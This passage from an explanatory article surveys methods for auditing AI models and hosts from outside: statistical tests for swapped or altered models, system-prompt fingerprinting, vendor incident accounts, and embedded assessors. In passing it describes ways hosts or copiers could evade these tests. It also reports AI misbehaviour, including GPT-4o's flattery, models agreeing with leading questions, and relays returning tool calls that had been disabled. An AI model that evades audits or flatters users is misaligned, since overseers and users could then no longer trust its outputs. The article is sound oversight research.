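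Gao and colleagues tried several measures of similarity. The best was a simple count of the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose each answer is a single token. One host returns "14" 80% of the time and "30" otherwise, and another returns each half the time. Two answers from the first host match with probability 0.68, two from the second with probability 0.5, and one from each with probability 0.5. The discrepancy is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5, or 0.18.

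With a limited sample, the estimated difference will rarely be exactly zero, even for identical models. To see how large it can get by chance, the investigator can run a permutation test, which means pooling all the answers, splitting them randomly into two groups and recalculating the difference, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of these random splits give a difference as large as the original one, the sources probably differ.

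Gao and colleagues' test used 25 prompts from Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of 10 answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. It had a median power of 77.4% against copies of a model that were quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their wording). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It also detected extra training on code more than half the time, even though the prompts were unrelated to code.

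In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a particular version of Meta's Llama hosted by one of nine companies. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and their answers seemed less varied than they should have been. In three sample continuations of a passage about a book of interviews, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B named the same publisher and year every time, while Meta's weights didn't. By one measure of the distance between models' outputs, this endpoint was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

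Such repetition could come from a lower temperature than the one requested or from other changes, and the test can't distinguish between them. A different distribution also isn't necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, the discrepancy between two endpoints only moderately predicted the gap in their accuracy. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this connection, and its code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

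### Cheaper tests for constant monitoring

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that running this test every hour for a year would cost about $146 at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with 14 cents for the paper's own method. That method uses the log probabilities that some APIs return, which show the probability the model assigned to each of the top 5 to 20 tokens. They reveal how close the alternatives were, whereas a single answer shows only the token the model sampled.

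The method sends the prompt "x", asks for one token and records the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method repeats the request and averages the values for each token. It then compares the averages from two periods:

S = (1/n) × Σ |a₁(t) − a₂(t)|

Here a₁(t) and a₂(t) are token t's average log probabilities in the two periods, and n is the number of tokens observed. A permutation test shows whether S is larger than chance would produce.

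In trials on slightly altered copies of five open models, the method could detect a single step of additional training. It scored 0.915 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.670 for model equality testing. Its main drawback is that it needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, returned them.

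For other endpoints, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely output. Even at temperature zero, rounding can decide which one the model outputs. To find such prompts, the researchers send thousands of very short inputs three times each and keep those that get more than one answer. A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, so only one of the two tokens keeps appearing.

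Three answers to one prompt aren't enough to show this, because if both tokens are equally likely, all three will agree a quarter of the time by chance. With five such prompts, the chance that every set of three agrees is about one in 1,000. This method scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. The closest earlier text-only method, a version of model equality testing at temperature zero, scored 0.88 and cost $67.

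Both methods found changes in commercial services. Log-probability tracking covered 189 endpoints for more than four months and flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose users might expect the most stability. The near-tie method followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One of these changes matched a public notice that Together AI had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Most of the others have no public explanation.

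Someone without API access can still compare saved answers from different dates. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with simple text features, such as word count and the share of long words. This method is less precise than testing through the API, and the two sets of questions need to be similar, or a change in what users ask will look like a change in the model.

### When a host sells the wrong model

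A host can save money by quietly serving a smaller or quantized version of the model it claims to offer. If the claimed model is open, an investigator can run a genuine copy for comparison. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) take one answer per prompt from the host and many from the genuine copy, then rank the host's answer among the others by a score based on the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the host's answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If the host's answers keep landing near one end, the models differ. The queries look like ordinary traffic, so it is harder for a dishonest host to recognize the test and serve the real model only to the tester.

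A host is harder to catch when it swaps the model for only some requests. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) simulated a host that sent a fraction of its requests to an 8-bit copy of a large model. When the fraction was 20%, model equality testing flagged the host about as often as it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test detected the swap less than 20% of the time even when every request went to the 8-bit copy. Gao and colleagues had found that the test detected 8-bit copies well, so its power evidently depends on details of the setup. Standard benchmarks were no better at detecting the swap, because the 8-bit copies scored almost the same as the originals.

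Services called relays resell access to closed models, and the vendor's official API can serve as the reference for testing them. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 relays offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They used factual questions that the official model answers correctly and several cheaper models get wrong. In each round, they also put the questions to the official API so that they wouldn't mistake a change in the official model for a fault in the relay.

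In the first round, the answers differed significantly from the official ones at seven of the ten relays that undercut the official price and at two of the ten that didn't. The difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07). When the researchers retested 35 relay-model combinations 11 to 18 days later, seven gained or lost a flag. A single audit is therefore weak evidence about how a relay will behave next month.

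Comparing answers also misses some faults. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had explicitly disabled tools. If an agent carried out such calls automatically, they could do more damage than a slightly weaker model would.

### Narrowing down the layer

A test that compares text can lead people to blame the wrong layer. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the weights of five small models fixed and added only a system message. Even when the message was a single space, model equality testing reported a different model in three of the five cases. Across three system messages of different lengths, it did so in 10 of 15 cases. The test correctly detected that the answers had changed, but anyone who took this as proof of a swapped model would have wrongly accused the host.

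Wang and colleagues propose telling models apart by the tools they choose. They ask a model to schedule a meeting and offer it, in random order, several tools that do the same job under different names, such as "create_event" and "schedule_meeting". Models have stable preferences among such names. These preferences come from training, and a short system prompt seldom changes them. With 20 tasks and 50 tries at each, the test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and gave one false alarm in the 15 comparisons where the system prompt had changed.

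Billing data can provide a second clue. APIs report how many input tokens they processed, and for an open model an investigator can calculate how many there should have been. A constant surplus suggests that the host added text. Of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% had counts that didn't match the model's official template, and one version of Llama 3.2 had 25 extra tokens. Five of the relays that Wu and colleagues tested reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. The surplus could come from a long hidden prompt or from inflated token counts, and one relay charged the customer for it.

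Together, these results can suggest which layer is responsible for a difference. On one endpoint serving Qwen3-14B, the text tests showed a difference, the tool test showed none, and the token count was one too high. A small change to the context would explain all three results without any change to the weights. On the Llama endpoint with 25 extra tokens, both kinds of test showed a difference, so either the added text was long enough to affect the choice of tools or the model was different too.

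The tool test also gives wrong results. It falsely flagged two of six unchanged models when the system prompt came from an agent framework, and it flagged a 4-bit copy of one model but not of another. Wang and colleagues could not confirm what the commercial hosts were running.

A change in ordinary settings can also look like a new model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a slight change in temperature only 8% of the time. But it also flagged 61% of cases in which only the reasoning effort had changed, between minimum and high. An investigator who ran such a test while a vendor was adjusting its default effort, as Anthropic did with Claude Code in March 2026, might wrongly report that the model had changed.

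*KBF* (2026), another audit method, describes its result as a fingerprint of the whole endpoint and does not claim to identify the weights alone. That is the right way to read all these tests. They can show that something changed, and comparing a well-chosen pair of routes can sometimes narrow down where, but they seldom show why. In one change that log-probability tracking found, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests an edit to the tokenizer, but usually there is no such clue. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

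### Testing for a known system prompt

Sometimes an investigator has a suspect prompt, perhaps from a leak or the vendor's own archive, and wants to know whether a product is using it. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that needs only the product's answers. It is intended for companies that think a competitor has copied their prompt.

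The investigator runs a model with the known prompt, asks 25 questions three times each, and does the same with an unrelated prompt on a similar subject. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the three lists for each question. The investigator puts the same questions to the product and calculates, for each one,

δ = similarity(product, known prompt) − similarity(unrelated prompt, known prompt)

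A positive δ means the product's answer is closer to the known prompt's answer than the unrelated prompt's answer is. If δ is positive for more than half the questions, the result is a match.

The test includes an unrelated prompt because any two correct answers to a factual question will look alike. For the same reason, some questions are nearly useless for the test. The choice of prompt explained 43% of the variation in answers to school mathematics problems, where prompts led to different styles of working, but less than 2% on a general knowledge test. Choosing the questions whose answers differed most between the known and unrelated prompts raised the test's score.

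On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, individual questions scored 0.876 on average when the product ran the same model as the investigator, and 0.725 when it ran a different one. A single question detected a real match 78.6% of the time. A majority vote over 25 questions would almost never miss a match if the questions were independent, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that similar questions tend to succeed or fail together, so the true detection rate is lower. A copier can also hide a match by adding one sentence that asks for a formal academic tone, which cut the score on a short-answer task from 0.978 to 0.547, barely better than guessing.

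The bigger problem for tracing misbehavior is that the test counts a paraphrase of the prompt as a match, though this makes sense for catching copies. In July 2025, the harm on X came from three lines added to Grok's prompt, and a test this tolerant could easily have indicated that Grok was using the published prompt. The test is better suited to showing that a product runs a completely different prompt from the one its vendor published.

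### Why the chatbot's own explanation isn't evidence

The easiest test is to ask the chatbot what went wrong. The answer is often fluent and specific, but the model predicts it the way it predicts any other text. The model has no record of which reward shaped a habit, which server handled the request, how that server rounded the weights, or what a filter removed afterwards. Its explanation is only a guess unless that information is in its training data or context.

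Cai and colleagues tested a simple form of self-diagnosis by asking four open models about themselves. When asked who they were, the models could usually name no more than their family or developer. When asked about their size or whether they were quantized, they answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and often refused or made up a figure. Three models from other companies were much less likely to identify themselves correctly after being told in the system prompt that they were Meta's LLaMA. These are older models, and newer ones may answer questions about themselves more accurately, but a model can't learn from its training that a server developed a fault this morning.

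A chatbot can describe its system prompt because the prompt is in its context. Grok users found a real instruction this way in February 2025. But the chatbot's account can be unreliable, and it may be instructed not to reveal the prompt. An investigator can check a quoted instruction by running the model through the API with and without that line.

A leading question can also produce the explanation. If a user asks, "Did your company tell you to say that?", a model that tends to agree may say yes. Testers can check for this by asking about a fault that never happened, such as why the assistant keeps recommending a brand it hasn't mentioned. If it apologizes and blames its training data, its explanation of the real fault deserves no more trust than its explanation of the invented one.

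## What outsiders cannot see

A chatbot can't explain its own fault, because most of the evidence is in records it never receives. Outside investigators don't receive most of those records either. How much they can work out without the records depends on which layer the fault is in, and on whether they have an ordinary account, API access or a copy of the weights.

| Layer | What a user can observe | What an API customer can add | What open weights would add | What stays with the vendor |
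| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | False facts, strange reactions to one string | The same fault with no system prompt | The tokenizer, and sometimes the base model | The training text |
| Post-training | Habits that arrive with a new model | Comparisons between dated versions | Comparisons with the base model, if it is public | Rewards, example answers, unfinished versions of the model |
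| System prompt | Sudden changes in one product, leaked or published prompts | Answers with and without a suspect line | Full control of the context | The exact text behind a given answer |
| Retrieved text | Citations, sometimes queries | The same question with a chosen page pasted in | The probability of each answer, given that page | Discarded results, stored copies of pages |
| Tool outputs | Sometimes a log of calls | Full outputs from the customer's own tools | Nothing about the vendor's tools | Raw outputs from the vendor's tools |
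| Inference code | Stray characters, intermittent errors | Failure rates by host and date | A trusted copy to compare with a host | Server settings, kernels, load |
| Wrapper | Trouble after long chats or breaks, any code on the user's machine | Answers that bypass the product | The same model in a different wrapper | Model routing, split tests, summaries |
| Output filter | Text that vanishes, fixed messages | Error codes | Answers without the filter | Unfiltered text, word lists, thresholds |

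Open weights help most with faults in the weights themselves. For the other layers they mainly provide something to compare the product with.

The last column can also cover several companies. The headphone shop has its assistant's conversations, but the model's developer has the training records, and a hosting company may have the server settings. Although the shop is the vendor, it knows no more than its customers do about the rewards used to train the model.

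### The least visible records

Nobody can determine the separate rewards used in training from a model's finished weights, and the training data is nearly as hard to recover. A public web archive shows what a developer could have collected, but not what the developer filtered out, repeated or had another model write.

It is hard to tell from an answer which model the vendor's servers routed the question to. Suppose a router sends 10% of questions to a small model that errs 20% of the time, and the rest to a large model that errs 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 questions, the small model gets 20 wrong and the large one 45. A user who blames every wrong answer on a switch to the small model will be mistaken about 69% of the time.

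Split tests add to the confusion because vendors run many at once. Ten tests, each with two options, can produce 1,024 versions of one product. The vendor has a list of who got which version, while users usually don't know that a test is running.

When an answer seems to have missed a page, the discarded search results can help show why. Suppose the shop's search finds 20 pages, the product gives the model three of them, and the answer cites one with an old policy. The customer sees the same citation whichever layer failed. If the current policy page wasn't among the 20, the search missed it. If it was among the 17 that the product dropped, the ranking or the wrapper is at fault. If it was among the three, the model didn't use it.

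A filter change can cancel out a change in the model. In the earlier filter example, the model gave 5 harmful answers per 1,000 requests and users saw 0.5. If the next model gives 10 and a stricter filter catches 95%, users still see 0.5. Only someone with the unfiltered text would know that the model's rate of harmful answers had doubled.

### Why did ChatGPT start swearing?

In August 2026, users reported that ChatGPT had begun to swear in ordinary conversations. The Jordanian news site خبرني's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية.. مستخدمون يلاحظون تغيرًا مفاجئًا* (2026) reported on August 18 that complaints had been appearing for two weeks. Two days later, TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs* described how its writer, Graham Barlow, was discussing an anime series when ChatGPT used the f-word to describe a character's actions. Barlow had written "God damn"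 earlier but nothing stronger. His colleagues had noticed the swearing too.

Barlow attributed the swearing to OpenAI's recent update of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. Вильтовский writes in *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом* that under this document the models avoid profanity by default, but the context, the tone or past conversations can override that. Reddit users suggested that ChatGPT had learned to swear from Reddit, was copying its users, or was trying to sound more human. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться* (2026) noted that the change coincided with free users' move to a new model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

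| Explanation | Likely layer | What it predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free users got a new model | Weights | Swearing starts when a user's model changes, and also appears through the API |
| OpenAI relaxed its rule | System prompt or post-training | A prompt change starts overnight and only in the app, while a training change arrives with new weights |
| ChatGPT copies the user's tone | Post-training, triggered by the conversation | Polite users with no saved history see almost no swearing |
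| ChatGPT learned it from Reddit | Pretraining | Older models trained on similar text swear too |
| OpenAI wanted a more human style | System prompt or post-training | Other informal language increases as well, even for polite users |

The Reddit explanation is the weakest, because developers had trained on Reddit posts for years. The model may have learned the words from those posts, but that doesn't explain why the swearing increased in August.

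The timing also counts against the Model Spec explanation, because OpenAI updated the document in the week of Barlow's article, after the complaints began. The company could have trained a model on a new rule before publishing it, but it is unclear from Viltovsky's summary whether the passage on profanity was new.

ChatGPT was probably copying users in part, since several Reddit users said it matched their own style. But another user said they had never sworn at it. Hi-News.ru also mentions more slang and livelier language, which fits a deliberate change of style, though a new model could cause the same change by accident.

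The most plausible explanation is that new weights made ChatGPT more likely to swear and informal chats triggered the swearing. This is a guess, partly because the reports don't show which model each user had. An A/B test would also explain why only some people noticed the change.

OpenAI had confirmed none of these explanations by August 21, and it doesn't appear to have published an explanation since. In November, TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) covered a report by Vals, a company that tests models. Its author, Connor Frank, found that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". This is some evidence of a wider change in how developers train models, but swearing over a failed task is a different situation from a chat about television.

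Outsiders could have narrowed down the cause in August by sending the same polite but opinionated messages about television characters to the old and new models through the API, then to the app from free and paid accounts with memory turned off. If only the new model swore through the API, the cause would be in its weights. If neither model did but the app still swore, the cause would probably be in the product. Repeating the messages with mild swearing added would measure how much the models copied the user's swearing. But if the cause was in the weights, only OpenAI's records could show whether it had intended the change.

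### How far to trust a vendor's explanation

Only the vendor can look up the full context, the reward scores or the server that handled a request, so its explanation is usually the best evidence available. But the vendor also has reasons to prefer some causes. A deleted prompt line sounds like a small problem that is already over, while a fault in the weights raises doubts about every product that uses them. xAI's statement that the cause of Grok's July 2025 posts was "independent of the underlying language model" was convenient for the company in this way, and its published tests didn't establish that the statement was true.

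Admissions that embarrass the vendor deserve more trust, because the vendor has little to gain from making them. OpenAI revealed that it launched the flattering version of GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts, and Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed three server bugs.

The vendor itself can also be unsure what caused a problem. Ezell and colleagues point out that the cause of the flattery wasn't obvious even to OpenAI, which wrote only that its changes "may have played a part". News reports tend to leave out such qualifications.

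Outsiders rarely get to compare a vendor's public account with its private one, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did so with Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version said AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

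The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but left out much of the doubt. It was about research speed, but an incident report on a product fault could go wrong in the same way by presenting the most likely cause as established.

### What makes an account checkable

An account is easier to check if it includes five things:

- *Dates*, which users can compare with their saved answers.
- *Affected versions*. These also show who should have been unaffected, so the same fault on an unaffected platform would count against the account.
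- *Rates*, which show whether the cause was big enough to explain the complaints.
- *The faulty text or code*, which lets others reproduce the failure.
- *A fix that outsiders can test*, ideally by undoing it and seeing whether the fault returns.

The main published accounts vary widely on these points.

| Account | Dates | Versions or products | Rates | Faulty text or code | Testable fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
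| xAI on Grok, May 2025 | Start only | Yes | No | No | No |
| xAI on Grok, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | Lines quoted | Not since Grok 3 became unavailable |
| OpenAI on GPT-4o's flattery | Yes | Yes | No | Rewards described | Only during the rollback |
| Anthropic on its servers, 2025 | Yes | Yes | For misrouting | Described | No |
| OpenAI on Codex, October 2025 | Some | Yes | For one bug | Described | For some parts |
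| Anthropic on Claude Code, 2026 | Yes | Yes | For one evaluation | Length limits quoted | For the effort setting |
| OpenAI on goblins, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Prompt quoted, reward described | For the Codex instruction |

OpenAI's goblin account is the easiest for outsiders to check, because anyone can run Codex without the instruction and count how often it mentions goblins. That test can confirm the habit but can't show what caused it.

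Anthropic's account of its server problems gives many dates and percentages, but outsiders have to trust the company about the faulty code. They have one partial check, because if the account is correct, the stray characters never appeared on Amazon's or Google's platforms.

xAI's July account is the reverse. It quoted the lines that mattered most, and while Grok 3 was available, anyone could have tested them. Without rates, though, nobody could tell whether their results matched the company's.

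These criteria measure how easily an outsider could catch a mistake, so a vague account may still be true. Even a detailed account may be incomplete. OpenAI's account of Codex listed even the causes its engineers had ruled out, which few vendors do, but it missed the fault that slowed some users' programs.

### The case for more access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument for wider access. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, as the tests in the previous section do. The paper argues that auditors also need white-box access, which covers the weights and the model's internal activity, and "outside-the-box" access to information such as training data, code, documentation and internal test results.

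The third kind often matters most for tracing a fault. An outsider couldn't find the Nerdy reward in a complete copy of GPT-5.5's weights, or a misrouted request in a copy of Claude's.

Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of information that investigators of agent incidents need. Activity logs record the model's inputs and outputs, including its reasoning, and a company that deletes them after a week may be unable to explain its own product's failure. System documentation and access cover details such as training and the system prompt. Tool information shows which tools the agent could use and whether they worked. Public incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning, so Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep all three kinds of records and give them to investigators on request.

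More recent arguments concern the timing of outside testing. Testers have often received only a finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise earlier, while a company is using the model internally, and that many depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

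Vendors have serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of computing and training are commercially sensitive. Publishing a filter's word list would show people how to evade it, and publishing conversation logs would expose users. These reasons are much weaker for a system prompt line that the company has already deleted, or for the percentage of requests a bug affected.

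### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside testers already had more access than an ordinary API provides. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of models, direct access to the models' reasoning, and versions with and without safety measures. Comparing versions with and without those measures can separate a model's behavior from the effect of its safeguards. But OpenAI reviewed and approved what the testers published, and its contracts made the outputs of unreleased models confidential.

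In late 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI began letting assessors work inside their companies. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six staff have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

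春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the METR team's access to internal tools as nearly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff. This defines the access by job instead of by layer, so it's unclear which layers the team can see. The access could include rewards, training data and monitoring records, but a risk team doesn't necessarily work with the routing or search behind an ordinary chat.

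The public sees much less than the assessors do. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, declined to provide the full report because the redacted information could help other developers. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

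OpenAI announced narrower arrangements with four organizations on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes most of the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce gives its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it can examine | Layers this opens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Versions saved during training, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring of internal use | Post-training, possibly some pretraining data |
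| METR | Saved versions, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Post-training |
| Transluce | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, internal alignment tests, past transcripts | The finished weights and the tests of post-training |
| Goodfire | Activity inside models, including during training | Weights |

This kind of access could let outsiders check an account like the one about goblins. With saved versions and outputs from a training run, METR could track how often a habit appeared during training, as OpenAI did. Apollo's task of finding out whether training rewarded models for undermining their safeguards is similar to finding out whether it rewarded the goblin habit.

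The arrangements' stated focus is alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so they offer little help with faults in a public product's search, routing or split tests. None of the four assignments would cover, for example, why ChatGPT swore at a television fan in August.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others,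 that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Von Arx's objection matters for tracing faults because engineers often know about a suspicious change that no document mentions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined.

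The pilots are also short. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Transluce has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.
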